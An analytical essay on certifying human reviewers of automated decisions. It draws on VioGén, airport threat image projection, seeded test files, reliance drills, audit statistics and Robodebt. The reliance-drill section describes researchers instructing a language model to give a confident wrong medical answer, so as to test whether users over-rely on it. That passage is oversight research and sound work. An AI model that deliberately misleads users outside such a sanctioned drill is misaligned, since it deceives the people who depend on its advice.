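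Spanish police use a system called VioGén to estimate the risk that a woman who has reported violence by a partner will be attacked again. The estimate affects how much protection she gets. The EDPS reports that officers followed the system in 95% of cases, citing an outside audit, Eticas' *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022). Both the audit and AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* took the figure from a 2014 study. The figure is weak evidence about officers today, because the police switched to a new version, VioGén-2, in October 2024 (Spain's Ministry of Territorial Policy, *The new protocol adapts the operating procedure to the dynamics*, 2025).

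Eticas concludes that officers were handing their judgement over to the system. That may be true, but, as with the Polish counsellors, the rate means little without knowing how often the system was wrong. *Protocol for the police gender violence risk assessment (VPR4.0)* (2019) followed 7,147 new complaints for 320 days. Police recorded new violence in 14.3% of cases. The tool had given a higher rating to 79% of those cases, and a low rating to only 35% of the rest. For every 1,000 women, that works out as follows:

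| | New violence recorded | No new violence recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Higher rating | 113 | 557 |
| Low rating | 30 | 300 |

Officers accepted 95% of the tool's ratings, but that doesn't show whether they were careless. The tool seemed to be wrong about 587 women. For 557 of them the rating seemed too high, and officers couldn't correct it because, as Martinez, Garcia and colleagues point out, they can raise the risk level but can't lower it. Many of those ratings may not have been mistakes anyway, since police protection may have prevented an attack. Officers could correct only the ratings of the other 30 women, which were too low. If officers raised 50 ratings in every 1,000, those 50 could have included all 30 women or none of them.

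This calculation combines figures from different years, and probably from different versions of the tool, so it doesn't show what the officers achieved, only that the same 95% is compatible with both excellent and useless review. In the benefits office, a caseworker could have a 5% override rate by rejecting every twentieth recommendation without opening the file, or by rejecting all the wrong recommendations and no others from a system that errs 5% of the time.

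A reviewer's override rate can at most give an upper limit on the share of errors she has caught. If 20% of the recommendations are wrong and a caseworker overrides 5% of them all, she has caught at most a quarter of the errors.

Agreement between reviewers, which the EDPS checklist also suggests recording, has the same weakness. Two caseworkers who confirm every recommendation agree 100% of the time. Two who each independently catch 80% of wrong recommendations and reject 10% of correct ones are far better reviewers, but if 2% of recommendations are wrong, they agree on only about 82% of files.

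### How airports test baggage screeners

Airports use *threat image projection* (TIP) to test the people who check X-ray images of baggage. The software adds a recorded image of a bomb, gun or knife to the X-ray of a real passenger's bag, usually for 1% to 4% of bags. A screener who suspects something presses a button and learns immediately whether the software added the item. If it did, she checks the X-ray again without the item; otherwise, staff search the bag. The test delays the passenger by a few seconds at most.

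In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed four years of results from 728 screeners at a European airport, covering almost 1.2 million test images. They first asked how many images it takes to tell good screeners from weaker ones. To answer this, they measured the scores' *reliability*, the share of the variation in scores between screeners that reflects real differences in skill rather than chance.

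| Reliability | What it is good enough for | Images needed per screener, average | Images needed in the last six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | A first indication | 125 | 189 |
| 0.8 | Decisions that affect the screener, such as extra training | 214 | 324 |
| 0.9 | Ideal for such decisions | 481 | 728 |

The numbers follow a standard formula. If a test has reliability r₁, a test k times as long has reliability

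r₂ = k × r₁ / (1 + (k − 1) × r₁)

Raising a test's reliability from 0.7 to 0.8 means making it about 1.7 times as long, and raising it to 0.9 means making it almost four times as long.

Screeners needed more images towards the end because nearly all of them had become good at the test. Once the average catch rate passed 90%, their scores were too close together to rank. This matters less to an employer who only wants to know whether each person meets a standard, because each person's score became slightly more precise.

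Buser and colleagues then compared the scores with the results of 1,184 covert tests, in which people hired by the airport tried to smuggle real prohibited items through in their bags. Screeners caught 79% of the items. The odds of catching the item were nearly 50% higher for a screener whose TIP score was one standard deviation above average. In a typical test, that would mean about an 85% chance of catching it instead of 79%.

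This is good evidence that results on seeded errors reflect real skill, though the link is moderate. An earlier study that Buser and colleagues cite found a correlation of 0.31 in one set of data and none in another. Buser and colleagues also averaged each screener's TIP results from the six months before and after a covert test, so they did not strictly predict its outcome. Screeners also caught a larger share of the fictional items than of the real ones. An employer could use such scores to compare reviewers or track them over time, but shouldn't assume that a reviewer who scores 90% catches 90% of real errors.

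It is harder to say whether TIP makes screeners better. Their scores rose over the four years, which could reflect practice and feedback, but also better recruitment or screeners getting to know the images. The airport said it replaced at least 10% of the images each year, so many may have stayed in use for several years. There was no comparison group without TIP.

Some fictional items look fake. For example, a projected bomb may lie at an odd angle to everything else in the tray. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025), in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, had 83 screeners examine 600 test images and found this problem in about one in six. Screeners found these items more easily, but the effect on scores was small. Without the badly aligned images, the airport's miss rate would have been an estimated 12.8% instead of 11.7%.

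A more serious weakness is that the airport's data had no usable false alarm rate. Screeners also stop bags for ordinary reasons, such as a large bottle of water, and the system did not separate these stops from mistakes. Buser and colleagues point to a version of TIP that inserts prepared images of whole bags. These can show harmless bags as well as dangerous ones, so this version can measure both the hit rate and the false alarm rate.

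### What EU law requires of screeners

EU law already requires the kind of test that the AI Act omits. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2015/1998* (2015), in the version kept in UK law, requires X-ray equipment operators to recertify at least every three years. Between certifications, they must either complete at least six hours of image training and testing every six months or, if they spend at least a third of their working hours on the equipment, train on the job with threat image projection (TIP). For the second option, the TIP library must contain at least 6,000 images of 1,500 different threat items. Employers must also evaluate each screener every six months, share the results with the screener and use them to plan further training.

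*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/920* (2025) made the certification rules more specific from January 2026. To recertify, a screener must pass a standardised image test and either a theory test or an interview. She also needs a practical test or an evaluation of her performance at work. If the authority hires a training institute to certify screeners, the institute must be independent of the screeners' employers and instructors. A certified instructor may still run the practical test, but the authority must approve the test and evaluate the results.

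The aviation rules define certification as a formal finding that a person has the competencies to do the job to an acceptable level, and they set out how to test those competencies. A gun looks much the same at every airport, but reviewers of automated decisions have to catch errors as different as a wrong recommendation about housing benefit and a wrong diagnosis. Lawmakers would therefore find it harder to set out a test for these reviewers, though each sector could have its own.

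### Blind tests and shared test sets

Forensic laboratories have long given analysts proficiency tests, but analysts usually know when they are taking one and may work more carefully. In a blind test, the sample arrives as if it were evidence from a real crime. For blind tests at the Houston Forensic Science Center in Texas, quality staff prepare mock evidence and send it through the normal process, so the test covers every step from the paperwork to the final report.

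The main difficulty is making the fake case convincing. A drug sample needs a plausible police report, packaging and case number. The laboratory also has to keep the fake case out of real records, so that a volunteer's fingerprint from a mock burglary doesn't end up in a police database as evidence of a crime.

In breast screening, by contrast, staff know when they are being tested. Under a British scheme called PERFORMS, people who read mammograms for the National Health Service examine a set of difficult cases with known outcomes and can compare their results with their colleagues'. Fewer than 1 in 100 women who attend screening have cancer, but the test set contains a far larger share, so a reader can be tested on many cancers in a few hours.

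A shared set makes comparisons fairer because every reader sees the same cases. In TIP, one screener may by chance get harder images than another, which is partly why each screener needs so many. A shared set also includes normal mammograms, so it can be used to measure false alarms. But it can't show how carefully someone works during routine screening, when cancers are rare and nobody is scoring her. A benefits agency could use a shared set to test whether caseworkers are able to recognise errors, and seeded errors to check whether they catch them in their daily work.

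### Planting errors in a benefits office

To plant an error safely, the agency should invent a claimant and build a complete file, with an income declaration, a tax record, a payslip and a wrong recommendation to stop the claimant's benefit. The file enters the caseworker's queue like any other. When the caseworker decides, the software records the decision and prevents it from taking effect. The caseworker then learns that the file was a test and, if she confirmed the recommendation, what she missed.

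Testing reviewers by changing the recommendation in a real claimant's file is too dangerous, although it would be easier and more realistic. If the software fails to intercept the decision, the claimant loses her rent money, and even a successful interception may delay her payment. The EDPS checklist recommends inserting anomalies only where this doesn't affect individuals.

The agency also needs invented files with correct recommendations. Otherwise, a caseworker who notices that a file is invented knows that she should reject the recommendation. Invented files are often easy to spot because the claimants have no history with the office, or because the files always arrive at the start of the month. Colleagues may also warn each other that there is a fake back-pay case going around. The agency can ask caseworkers afterwards whether they suspected that a file was invented.

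Seeding also makes errors more common, and therefore easier to spot. Suppose a caseworker reviews 1,000 recommendations a year, of which 20 are wrong. If the agency adds 59 seeded errors, 7.5% of her files contain an error instead of 2%, and her score will probably be higher as a result. While the programme runs, the extra alertness helps real claimants too, so the higher score isn't a problem, but it would be a poor guide to her work after the programme stopped.

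Reviewers may also come to look only for the test items. Buser and colleagues warn that screeners who only ever meet threats through threat image projection may assume a bag is safe once the system tells them it contains no fictional item. They see this as a reason to keep sending real items through in covert tests.

Finally, the agency can only plant errors it knows about. If a new version of the system mishandles claimants with two employers, but the test files contain only back-pay errors, the agency won't find out that caseworkers miss the new ones. The aviation rules partly address this problem by permitting a form of classroom training that combines the test images screeners miss most often with images of recently captured threat items. An agency could similarly build new test files from successful appeals.

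An agency needs separate test files for omission errors. To find out whether a caseworker notices a missing child, it has to give her a file that the system did not flag. Testing caseworkers can't fix a process in which nobody reviews unflagged files.

### Weakening the advice on purpose

*Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (Hunter, Moulange and colleagues, 2024) proposes testing people who work with AI advice through *reliance drills*, in which an investigator secretly makes the AI perform worse and watches whether the user follows its advice. Unlike seeding, which adds a case to the queue, a drill changes the advice on a case the user already has. This takes little work with a language model. When Hunter and colleagues instructed one to mislead the user, it gave a confident but wrong answer to a question about heart sounds that it normally got right.

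Hunter and colleagues' procedure starts with deciding what kind of mistake to introduce and assessing the risk. After the drill, the investigator repairs any harm, explains the exercise to the user and, if necessary, corrects her reliance on the system, starting with a simple warning. In their example, doctors use AI to draft emails to patients. About one draft in a thousand contains a small but important medical error, and the software blocks any email that a doctor tries to send during the drill. Doctors can suspend drills when an email is urgent. For some work, such as commanding nuclear weapons, they would allow drills only in a separate training environment.

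At that rate, a doctor who sent 5,000 emails a year would face about five drills. Five drills might remind her to read the drafts, but they are far too few to measure how well she reads them. The proposal also flags a user as possibly over-reliant after a single failure, though even a doctor who catches 80% of errors would fail one drill in five. A doctor could also pass every drill by rejecting every draft.

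Hunter and colleagues recognise that drills could make people too suspicious of good advice, damage morale or drive staff to use AI tools that nobody monitors. They outline a trial with about 150 medical students to test whether drills reduce over-reliance without lowering overall performance, but report no results. Reliance drills are a reasonable idea, but no direct evidence supports them yet. The nearest evidence comes from phishing simulations, which Hunter and colleagues offer as a model. The large study at UC San Diego Health found that training people who fell for simulated phishing did very little.

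### Taking the system away

A caseworker who confirms a wrong recommendation may not know the rule about back pay, or may know it but have trusted the system. The agency can find out which by giving her similar files without a recommendation.

| File without a recommendation | Similar file with a wrong recommendation | Likely problem |
|---|---|---|
| She gets it right | She gets it right | None with this type of error |
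| She gets it right | She gets it wrong | She relies too much on the system |
| She gets it wrong | She gets it wrong | She lacks the knowledge or skill |

This comparison is close to how Hunter and colleagues define over-reliance, which is following advice on a problem that the user would solve better alone. One pair of files proves little, since one file may be harder or the caseworker may have been tired. The agency needs many pairs, and for each pair it should show half the caseworkers the recommendation on one file and half on the other.

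Testing reviewers without the system can also detect deskilling early. But on its own, such a test doesn't measure automation bias, because reviewers have no system output to trust. A caseworker could score 95% on it and still confirm whatever the system recommends when she uses it.

The agency could build the same test into ordinary work. The EDPS suggests asking reviewers for their own decision before they see the system's, where time allows. Each file would then show whether the recommendation changed the reviewer's mind, and someone could check whether the change was for the better. But the reviewer would have to work out every case from scratch, which would lose much of the time the agency bought the system to save.

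### Giving the file to two people

In independent double review, two caseworkers decide the same file without seeing each other's decision, and a third person settles disagreements. The EDPS distinguishes this from sequential review, in which a second caseworker checks the first one's decision. Sequential review is a weaker test because the second caseworker may defer to her colleague much as she might defer to the system.

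If two people review the same files, their results can be used to estimate how many errors both missed, without any invented files. Suppose Anna rejects 16 wrong recommendations, Ben rejects 15, and 12 of these are the same. Anna caught 12 of Ben's 15, which suggests she catches about 80% of errors. Her 16 would then be 80% of the total, so there were about 20 errors. Together they found 19, so they both missed about one. Biologists use the same method to estimate how many fish are in a lake.

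The estimate assumes that Anna is as likely to catch an error Ben misses as one he catches, but some errors are obvious to everyone. Suppose both caseworkers catch 10 obvious errors out of 20, and the other 10 can be found only in a payslip that neither opens. Anna caught every error that Ben caught, so her estimated catch rate is 100%, although her real rate is 50%. Two people with the same training and the same screen are likely to miss the same errors, so this method will usually overestimate their catch rates.

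### Checking decisions afterwards

In an audit, someone decides a sample of finished cases again, preferably without knowing what the reviewer decided. An audit uses real cases and can reveal kinds of error that nobody knew about. But it comes too late for some of the people affected, as the EDPS notes, and an auditor can be as lenient as the attorneys at the US Board of Veterans' Appeals.

The bigger problem in judging one person is that an audit finds so few errors. The EDPS checklist gives a 10% sample as an example. If a caseworker reviews 1,000 recommendations a year, 20 of which are wrong, and catches only half of the errors, ten slip through. A random 10% sample has about a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) of containing none of those ten. A colleague with the same caseload who catches 80% of the errors misses four, and has about a 66% chance of a clean audit. A clean audit therefore does little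 to distinguish the two reviewers.

The agency will find more errors if it samples more heavily from files where they are likely, such as those in which two income records conflict. The EDPS recommends closer scrutiny of high-risk and low-confidence cases. Such a sample will contain a higher share of errors than the caseworker's work as a whole, so the agency has to correct for the sampling before it reports an error rate.

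An audit is a good way to measure false alarms, though. Every rejection is on record, so the agency can check a large number of them and count how many of the rejected recommendations were correct.

### How many errors does a test need?

If a caseworker catches 8 of 10 seeded errors, her score is 80%, but luck may have raised or lowered it. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true catch rates that fit the result, runs from about 44% to 97%, so she could be catching nearly all the errors or missing more than half.

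| Result | 95% interval for the true catch rate |
|---|---|
| 8 of 10 | 44% to 97% |
| 16 of 20 | 56% to 94% |
| 40 of 50 | 66% to 90% |
| 80 of 100 | 71% to 87% |

Real work can't provide these numbers quickly. A caseworker who reviews 1,000 cases a year from a system that is wrong in 2% of them encounters only 20 errors, and nobody knows which cases contain them.

A strict standard needs even more seeded errors. Suppose the agency wants to show with 95% confidence that a caseworker misses fewer than 5% of errors. If she really missed 5%, her chance of catching all of n seeded errors would be 0.95ⁿ, which first falls below 5% at n = 59. The test therefore needs at least 59 seeded errors, and with 59 she has to catch every one. But a caseworker who catches 99% of errors would still fail that test about 45% of the time, because her chance of catching all 59 is 0.99⁵⁹, or 55%.

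Allowing a few misses makes the test fairer but longer. Each row of the next table sets the same standard.

| Misses allowed | Seeded errors needed | Chance that someone who catches 99% passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 55% |
| 1 | 93 | 76% |
| 2 | 124 | 87% |
| 3 | 153 | 93% |

Few agencies will plant 153 errors a year for each caseworker. Shorter tests are still worthwhile, because they are much better at finding very weak reviewers, such as those who confirm nearly everything, than at proving that someone is excellent. Suppose an agency plants 10 errors and looks more closely at anyone who catches fewer than 5. This would flag about 97% of caseworkers who normally catch only one error in five, and fewer than 1% of those who normally catch four in five.

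Ten test cases each are too few to rank caseworkers. If 100 caseworkers all had a true catch rate of 80%, about 11 would catch all 10 and about three would catch 5 or fewer. A manager who praised the first group and retrained the second would be treating equally skilled people differently because of chance.

The agency can pool results across caseworkers to get a larger sample. If 20 caseworkers face 10 seeded errors each and catch 160 of the 200, the office's catch rate is somewhere around 74% to 85%. That is precise enough to judge a course or a new screen design, but the pooled rate can hide one caseworker who misses every seeded error.

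Pooling one caseworker's results over time avoids that problem but can hide a decline in skill. If she catches 80% of errors from January to June and 50% from July to December, her yearly score is 65%. A score based on her last 50 or so seeded errors would show the decline sooner. The agency should also start a new count when the system changes, because a score from the old version may not apply to the new one.

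Airports can test screeners this way because each screener checks so many bags. The screeners in Buser's study saw an average of 345 test images every six months, in 2.9% of bags, which implies that each checked almost 12,000 bags in that time. At the same rate, a caseworker who reviews 1,000 files a year would see about 30 seeded errors a year and would need more than three years to see 100.

### When there is no right answer

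A tester can't plant a wrong decision among a reviewer's cases when people disagree about which decision is right, as they do about parole. But the tester can still examine how the reviewer reaches her decision.

One way is to give her pairs of invented files, weeks apart, that differ in a single respect:

- The files differ only in something irrelevant, such as the prisoner's name. Her decision should stay the same.
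- The files differ in something that clearly matters, such as a completed treatment programme. Her reasoning should take account of it.
- The files are identical except for the risk score. The difference between her decisions shows how much weight she gives it.
- The score in one file rests on another man's conviction. She should notice, whatever she then decides about parole.

The last of these is an ordinary seeded error, so testers can measure how often reviewers catch such factual errors, even where they can't measure how often reviewers catch a wrong final decision.

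The tester can also have a reviewer's written reasons assessed. Two assessors who don't know her decision or the automated score could check whether each fact she relies on is in the file and whether she deals with the evidence on the other side. Someone would first have to remove the decision from the text. The EDPS says that reviewers need guidance on what makes a decision good when there is no clear truth to compare it with. Assessors need the same guidance, or they will mark down reasons they disagree with.

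These tests have limits. A reviewer can be consistent without judging well, for example by refusing parole to everyone. Writing good reasons is also easier than following them, and she may write hers after deciding based on the score. The pair of files with different scores is the best check on that. If her decision changes with the score but her written reasons never mention it, they don't explain how she decided.

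## What would continuing certification look like, and is it worth the cost?

Under continuing certification, reviewers pass a test before they decide cases alone, take another when their last result may be out of date because time has passed or the system has a new version, and stop reviewing if they keep failing. The tests would be of little use if nothing depended on the results. At an agency with 40 reviewers, a modest scheme might take about a tenth of their reviewing time. That is probably worthwhile where a wrong decision can make someone lose their home. But the scheme can't make up for an employer who doesn't want errors found, and there is no direct evidence yet on how many wrong decisions it would prevent.

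### From the entry test to suspension

The caseworker's onboarding would end with a day of test files in the software she will use at work. Forty files, half of them with errors, would take just under seven hours at ten minutes each. The errors should cover every known way the system fails, including missed flags.

If the agency failed anyone who caught 12 or fewer of the 20 errors, it would fail about 87% of reviewers whose true catch rate is 50% and about 3% of those whose true catch rate is 80%. The agency also needs a limit on false alarms.

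She and an experienced reviewer would then decide her first real cases separately and compare their answers. This would give her feedback that the job will rarely provide later.

A reviewer's certificate should name the type of decision, the system and its version, much as a pilot's check covers one type of aircraft. It should also state the pace at which she was tested. If she passed with ten minutes a file, the result is weak evidence of how she would do with three, so the certificate should lapse if her manager triples her caseload.

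Four things would set off a retest:

| Trigger | Example | What the reviewer does |
|---|---|---|
| Time | A year has passed | Reviews 20 seeded errors and 20 correct test files, spread over the year |
| Absence | She returns after three months away | Takes a short test and works under supervision until she passes |
| A system update | The new version makes different errors | Practises on the new errors, then takes a test on them |
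| Poor results | She misses several seeded errors in a row, or appeals reveal a type of error she misses | Takes a full test early |

The one-year and three-month intervals are only starting points, because nobody has measured how fast this skill fades in working reviewers. If scores hold steady, the agency can test less often.

Some updates don't require retesting reviewers. The agency can run the old and new versions on the same past files and look for cases that only the new one gets wrong. If it finds none, reviewers can keep their certificates. If the developer releases a new version every few weeks, installing fewer of them would be more sensible than repeatedly retesting everyone.

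A caseworker who fails should first get coaching on what went wrong. If she fails again, she should move to other work at the same pay until she passes. Requiring two failures protects good reviewers from bad luck. With the pass mark above, someone who catches 80% of errors has about a 0.1% chance of failing twice in a row, while someone who catches half has about a 75% chance.

The person who runs the tests shouldn't report to the manager who sets the targets, since that manager loses staff whenever someone fails. In *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act*, Levitina (2024) suggests a role for the data protection officer, who already monitors the organisation's compliance independently. She also proposes including periodic assessments of reviewers in the fundamental rights impact assessments that the AI Act requires for some systems. A data protection officer may know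 little about back pay, though, so an experienced caseworker from another office would have to help write the files.

### When is onboarding enough?

The full scheme would be excessive for many decisions.

| Decision under review | Harm if the reviewer misses an error | Reasonable minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Sending a claimant a reminder letter | A needless letter | Onboarding |
| Rejecting a job applicant | A lost chance, which the applicant may never learn about | Entry test, yearly retest and paired files to check for discrimination |
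| Stopping housing benefit | Lost rent money, perhaps for months | The full scheme |
| Keeping a prisoner in custody | Lost liberty | The full scheme for factual errors, and more than one reviewer |

Training reviewers only at onboarding is reasonable when a mistake is easy to undo and someone will notice it quickly. For example, a wrongly rejected applicant could easily be invited back, but only if somebody discovers the mistake.

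One-off training can also be enough for a short posting. A temporary reviewer who spends six weeks clearing a backlog will leave before her skills have much time to fade. She should still take the entry test if she can stop people's benefits, because the course may not have taught her those skills well.

### What would it cost?

If an agency has 40 reviewers who each handle 1,000 cases a year at ten minutes a case, they spend about 6,667 hours a year reviewing 40,000 cases.

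The agency needs to give each reviewer at least 59 seeded errors to show that she misses under 5%, and with only 59 she must catch them all. Testing every reviewer this way takes 2,360 test cases, which is 5.9% of the caseload, or about 393 hours. But a reviewer who normally catches 80% of errors would have about a two in a million chance of passing, so an office made up of such reviewers would have nobody certified to review cases.

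The 393 hours also leave out much of the work. The next table assumes one correct test file for every wrong one, two hours to build each file, and a single set of files for the whole office. It also assumes eight reviewers a year need six hours of coaching each, which also takes up the coach's time.

| Hours a year | 59 errors per reviewer | 20 errors per reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewing the test files | 787 | 267 |
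| Building the files | 236 | 80 |
| Coaching | 96 | 96 |
| Running the scheme | 400 | 200 |
| **Total** | **1,519** | **643** |
| Share of review time | 23% | 10% |

The smaller scheme is the better choice for most agencies. Whether it is worth 643 hours depends mainly on how many more errors it helps reviewers catch. If 2% of recommendations are wrong, the office sees 800 wrong ones a year. Raising the average catch rate by five percentage points would spare 40 people a wrongful stop, at about 16 hours of staff time each. That seems a good use of staff time if it keeps someone's rent paid, and the agency would also have fewer appeals.

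The scheme could be worthwhile even if reviewers learn nothing from the tests. A reviewer who confirms everything lets through all 20 wrong recommendations she sees in a year. Replacing her with someone who catches 80% of them would spare 16 people a wrong decision. If the office has just one such reviewer, finding her takes about 40 hours for each person spared.

The agency could instead use the same 643 hours to give every reviewer two more days of training, or to spend 58 more seconds on every file, which means about 88 fewer cases per reviewer. Extra training makes sense if reviewers don't know the rules, and extra time if they know them but are too rushed to open the payslip.

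A small trial could help the agency choose. Testing each reviewer on ten seeded errors would take 67 hours and give a fairly precise estimate of the whole office's catch rate. The agency could then give half the reviewers more time and the other half more training, and test everyone again. I would do this before paying for a permanent scheme.

### Existing credentials don't test this

An agency can't buy such a certificate ready-made. The best-known credential in the field, the AI Governance Professional certificate of the International Association of Privacy Professionals, has a multiple-choice exam on laws, risks and governance methods. Holders renew it through hours of further education. ISACA, an association of IT auditors, also uses a multiple-choice exam for its credential in auditing AI. These credentials suit people who write an agency's AI policy or audit its systems, but passing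 the exams doesn't show that someone would catch a wrong recommendation about housing benefit.

Technical standards don't fill the gap either. ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI, requires organisations to make sure their staff are competent on the basis of education, training or experience, and to keep evidence of it, which might be no more than an attendance list. In 2023, the legal scholar Johann Laux found that the international standards published by then gave no further detail on how to make oversight effective. One of the documents he cites calls for a "qualified human in the loop" without defining "qualified". The European standards meant to support the AI Act are late. Levitina warns that without a duty to check reviewers' competence, the Act's requirements may have no effect in practice.

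### Can people do the job at all?

Certification assumes that some people can meet the standard. Green (2022) doubts this. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, he examined 41 policies on human oversight and concluded that, according to most research, people can't reliably do what these policies require. Agencies adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff, then ask the same staff to check its predictions, which is harder than making their own.

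Green also argues that requiring oversight makes bad algorithms look acceptable. In *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult a risk score in sentencing as long as they used their own discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence, reasoning that he would have received the same one without the score. As Green points out, a score that can't change any sentence has no purpose. Certification could make this problem worse, since an agency with a faulty system could answer its critics by pointing to its certified reviewers.

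The first argument is strongest for predictions, such as whether a prisoner will reoffend, and weaker for housing benefit decisions, where the caseworker can open a payslip that the system never read. Green himself cites an evaluation of a child welfare tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, in which staff overrode many of its errors. He also says it is an open question how far better training and design could improve oversight.

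Green's remedy requires something like an entry test. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to show through experiments, including some with practitioners, that people can oversee it. The public or an elected body would then have to approve its use. If 40 well-trained reviewers catch only a third of the errors in such a test, the agency should fix the system or drop it rather than certify the best reviewers. Certification therefore answers his objection only if poor results count against the system as well as the reviewers.

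It doesn't answer his last point, that even perfect reviewers can't make an unjust system just. If the system's rule is unlawful, a reviewer who applies it without error still does harm.

### When the employer wants something else

That happened in Australia's Robodebt scheme, which APSC's *Taskforce establishment and inquiry outcomes* dates from July 2015 to November 2019, including an early manual phase. The scheme spread a person's yearly income evenly over the year. Someone who earned A$2,000 a fortnight for six months and then claimed benefits for six months would appear to have earned A$1,000 a fortnight all year, and therefore to owe money. The New Daily (2023) reported that the government wrongly recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people.

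In 2016 the compliance officer Colleen Taylor warned that staff were "being asked to ignore evidence that no debt exists", according to The Mandarin's *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report*. The Canberra Times reports that her warnings went unheeded and that she retired in mid-2017. Another official told the inquiry that senior staff resisted an overhaul because budget targets required more interventions, according to The New Daily (2022).

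Taylor would presumably have passed a test on this error, but she lacked the power to stop it. Still, Robodebt isn't a fair test of trained reviewers, because the government designed the scheme to do without them. The inquiry's findings, reproduced by Self-Employed Australia, describe reducing human involvement as critical to the predicted savings. Information Age reports that the department hoped to carry out as many interventions in a week as it usually did in a year.

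Australia has a similar problem. Since November 2025, a compulsory tool has decided how much support older people qualify for, using information that human assessors collect. The assessors can't override the tool, and the department has received 834 requests for internal review, according to iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making*. The Senate has passed a bill that would let assessors override it, but a think tank's November 2026 report, covered in Tin Tức's *Lo ngại rủi ro khi AI tham gia quyết định hành chính*, still describes them as unable to correct wrong results. Certifying assessors would be pointless until they can correct those results.

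Reviewers can also follow their employer's interests without being told to. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues) reports an experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre with 1,411 professionals in recruitment and banking. Each made 12 choices between two applicants. Some worked alone, some had advice from an AI that ignored gender and nationality, and others had advice from one that favoured men and Germans. The researchers told this last group that relying on the AI might lead them to discriminate.

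The professionals followed the discriminatory AI as readily as the fair one. Without AI they had somewhat favoured women, but with the discriminatory AI they favoured men. They often ignored both systems' advice, so they weren't trusting it blindly. Only 13 people volunteered to be interviewed, and in the interviews they put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness.

The experiment paid participants according to how well their chosen applicants performed, and most would have earned more by following either AI. It therefore shows what reviewers do when they know about a bias but their pay depends on something else. A knowledge test would not have revealed the problem, and ordinary seeded errors might not have either. To detect it, an assessor would need paired files that differ only in gender or nationality.

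EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends giving decision-makers clearer guidelines on when to override the AI and data on their own performance and possible biases. A certification scheme could provide that data. To deal with a case like Taylor's, the assessor would also need the power to report a pattern of errors to someone above the manager and have the system suspended. Levitina adds that reviewers who report failures need protection from retaliation.

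### Would a better screen work better?

If the caseworker misses the payslip because it is two clicks away, moving it to the first screen may help more than another course. The trial in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* supports this. It randomly split 72 AI-trained physicians into two groups, and both diagnosed six written cases with advice from ChatGPT. Three of the cases contained deliberate errors. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, plus an accuracy rating and a traffic-light signal for each case. That group scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

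This is a useful gain from a change that needs no time away from work. But the trial didn't compare the cues with retraining, so it can't show which works better. The traffic light also added information, because it combined ratings from three other language models into a second opinion for physicians. Other models may easily spot an error that researchers have planted in one model's answer, but they could share its real mistakes. A green light on a wrong answer might then make physicians more likely to accept it.

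There are also problems that interface design can't solve. In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) followed eight university tutors for three months as they checked an AI assistant's conversations with students. The researchers changed the interface in six ways. A filter that let tutors choose which conversations to concentrate on made the work more interesting, and a sharing feature helped them feel part of a team. But the tutors still didn't know whether their corrections made any difference, because nobody was collecting that feedback for the interface to show.

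An agency should therefore improve the screen first, since that is cheap and helps everyone, and then use seeded errors to check whether it worked. If the office's catch rate rises enough, the agency may need less retraining. It will still need some testing, because a new version of the system could make errors that the improved screen doesn't reveal.

### Surveillance, blame and who sees the results

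Secret test files are a form of surveillance. A manager could use the scores to set pay or to get rid of someone who complains, and reviewers might respond by rejecting anything that looks like a test. The agency should tell reviewers that it plants errors, but not where, and use individual scores only for coaching and certification. The reviewer and the assessor need to see those scores, but the reviewer's manager only needs to know whether the certificate is valid.

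A certificate can also make it easier to blame a caseworker. After police in Detroit arrested a man because of a false face recognition match, the police chief blamed sloppy investigative work, and the detective faced discipline. Green notes that the same chief had admitted the system was wrong 96% of the time. An agency could similarly argue that a certified caseworker should have known better. The EDPS warns against using human involvement to deflect accountability. One safeguard is to record the conditions she worked under, such as her caseload and what the screen showed her, so that investigators don't look only at her conduct.

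Laux approaches these problems through what he calls institutionalised distrust. Democracies earn trust partly by planning for officials who are incompetent or have bad motives, and he thinks oversight of AI should do the same. He proposes rotating the outside auditors who check AI systems, so they don't go easy on a client to win repeat business. The same reasoning applies to whoever tests the reviewers. Laux acknowledges that an assessor who moves on too soon never gets to know the system well.

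He also suggests that groups make the decisions, as juries do. The AI Act requires two people to confirm some biometric identifications, but Laux argues that a group needs a third member to gain much from pooling its judgements. If three caseworkers each catch 80% of errors independently, a majority vote catches about 90%. The gain is smaller if they miss the same errors, and reviewing every file three times would take the agency another 13,333 hours a year. That is over 20 times as many hours as the smaller certification scheme needs, so it makes sense only for the most serious decisions.

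Publishing the results is much cheaper. Laux wants public bodies to share the results of tests on their overseers, and says standards under the AI Act should require this. An agency could publish the office's catch rate and false alarm rate for each version of the system, without naming anyone. Claimants, courts and journalists could then judge whether the review protects people, and the agency would find it harder to deflect criticism by pointing to its certificates. Current practice falls far short of this. A 2025 review of 23 Australian agencies with the power to automate decisions, reported in IDM's *Agencies Fail Transparency Test on Decision Systems*, found that only four disclosed doing so.
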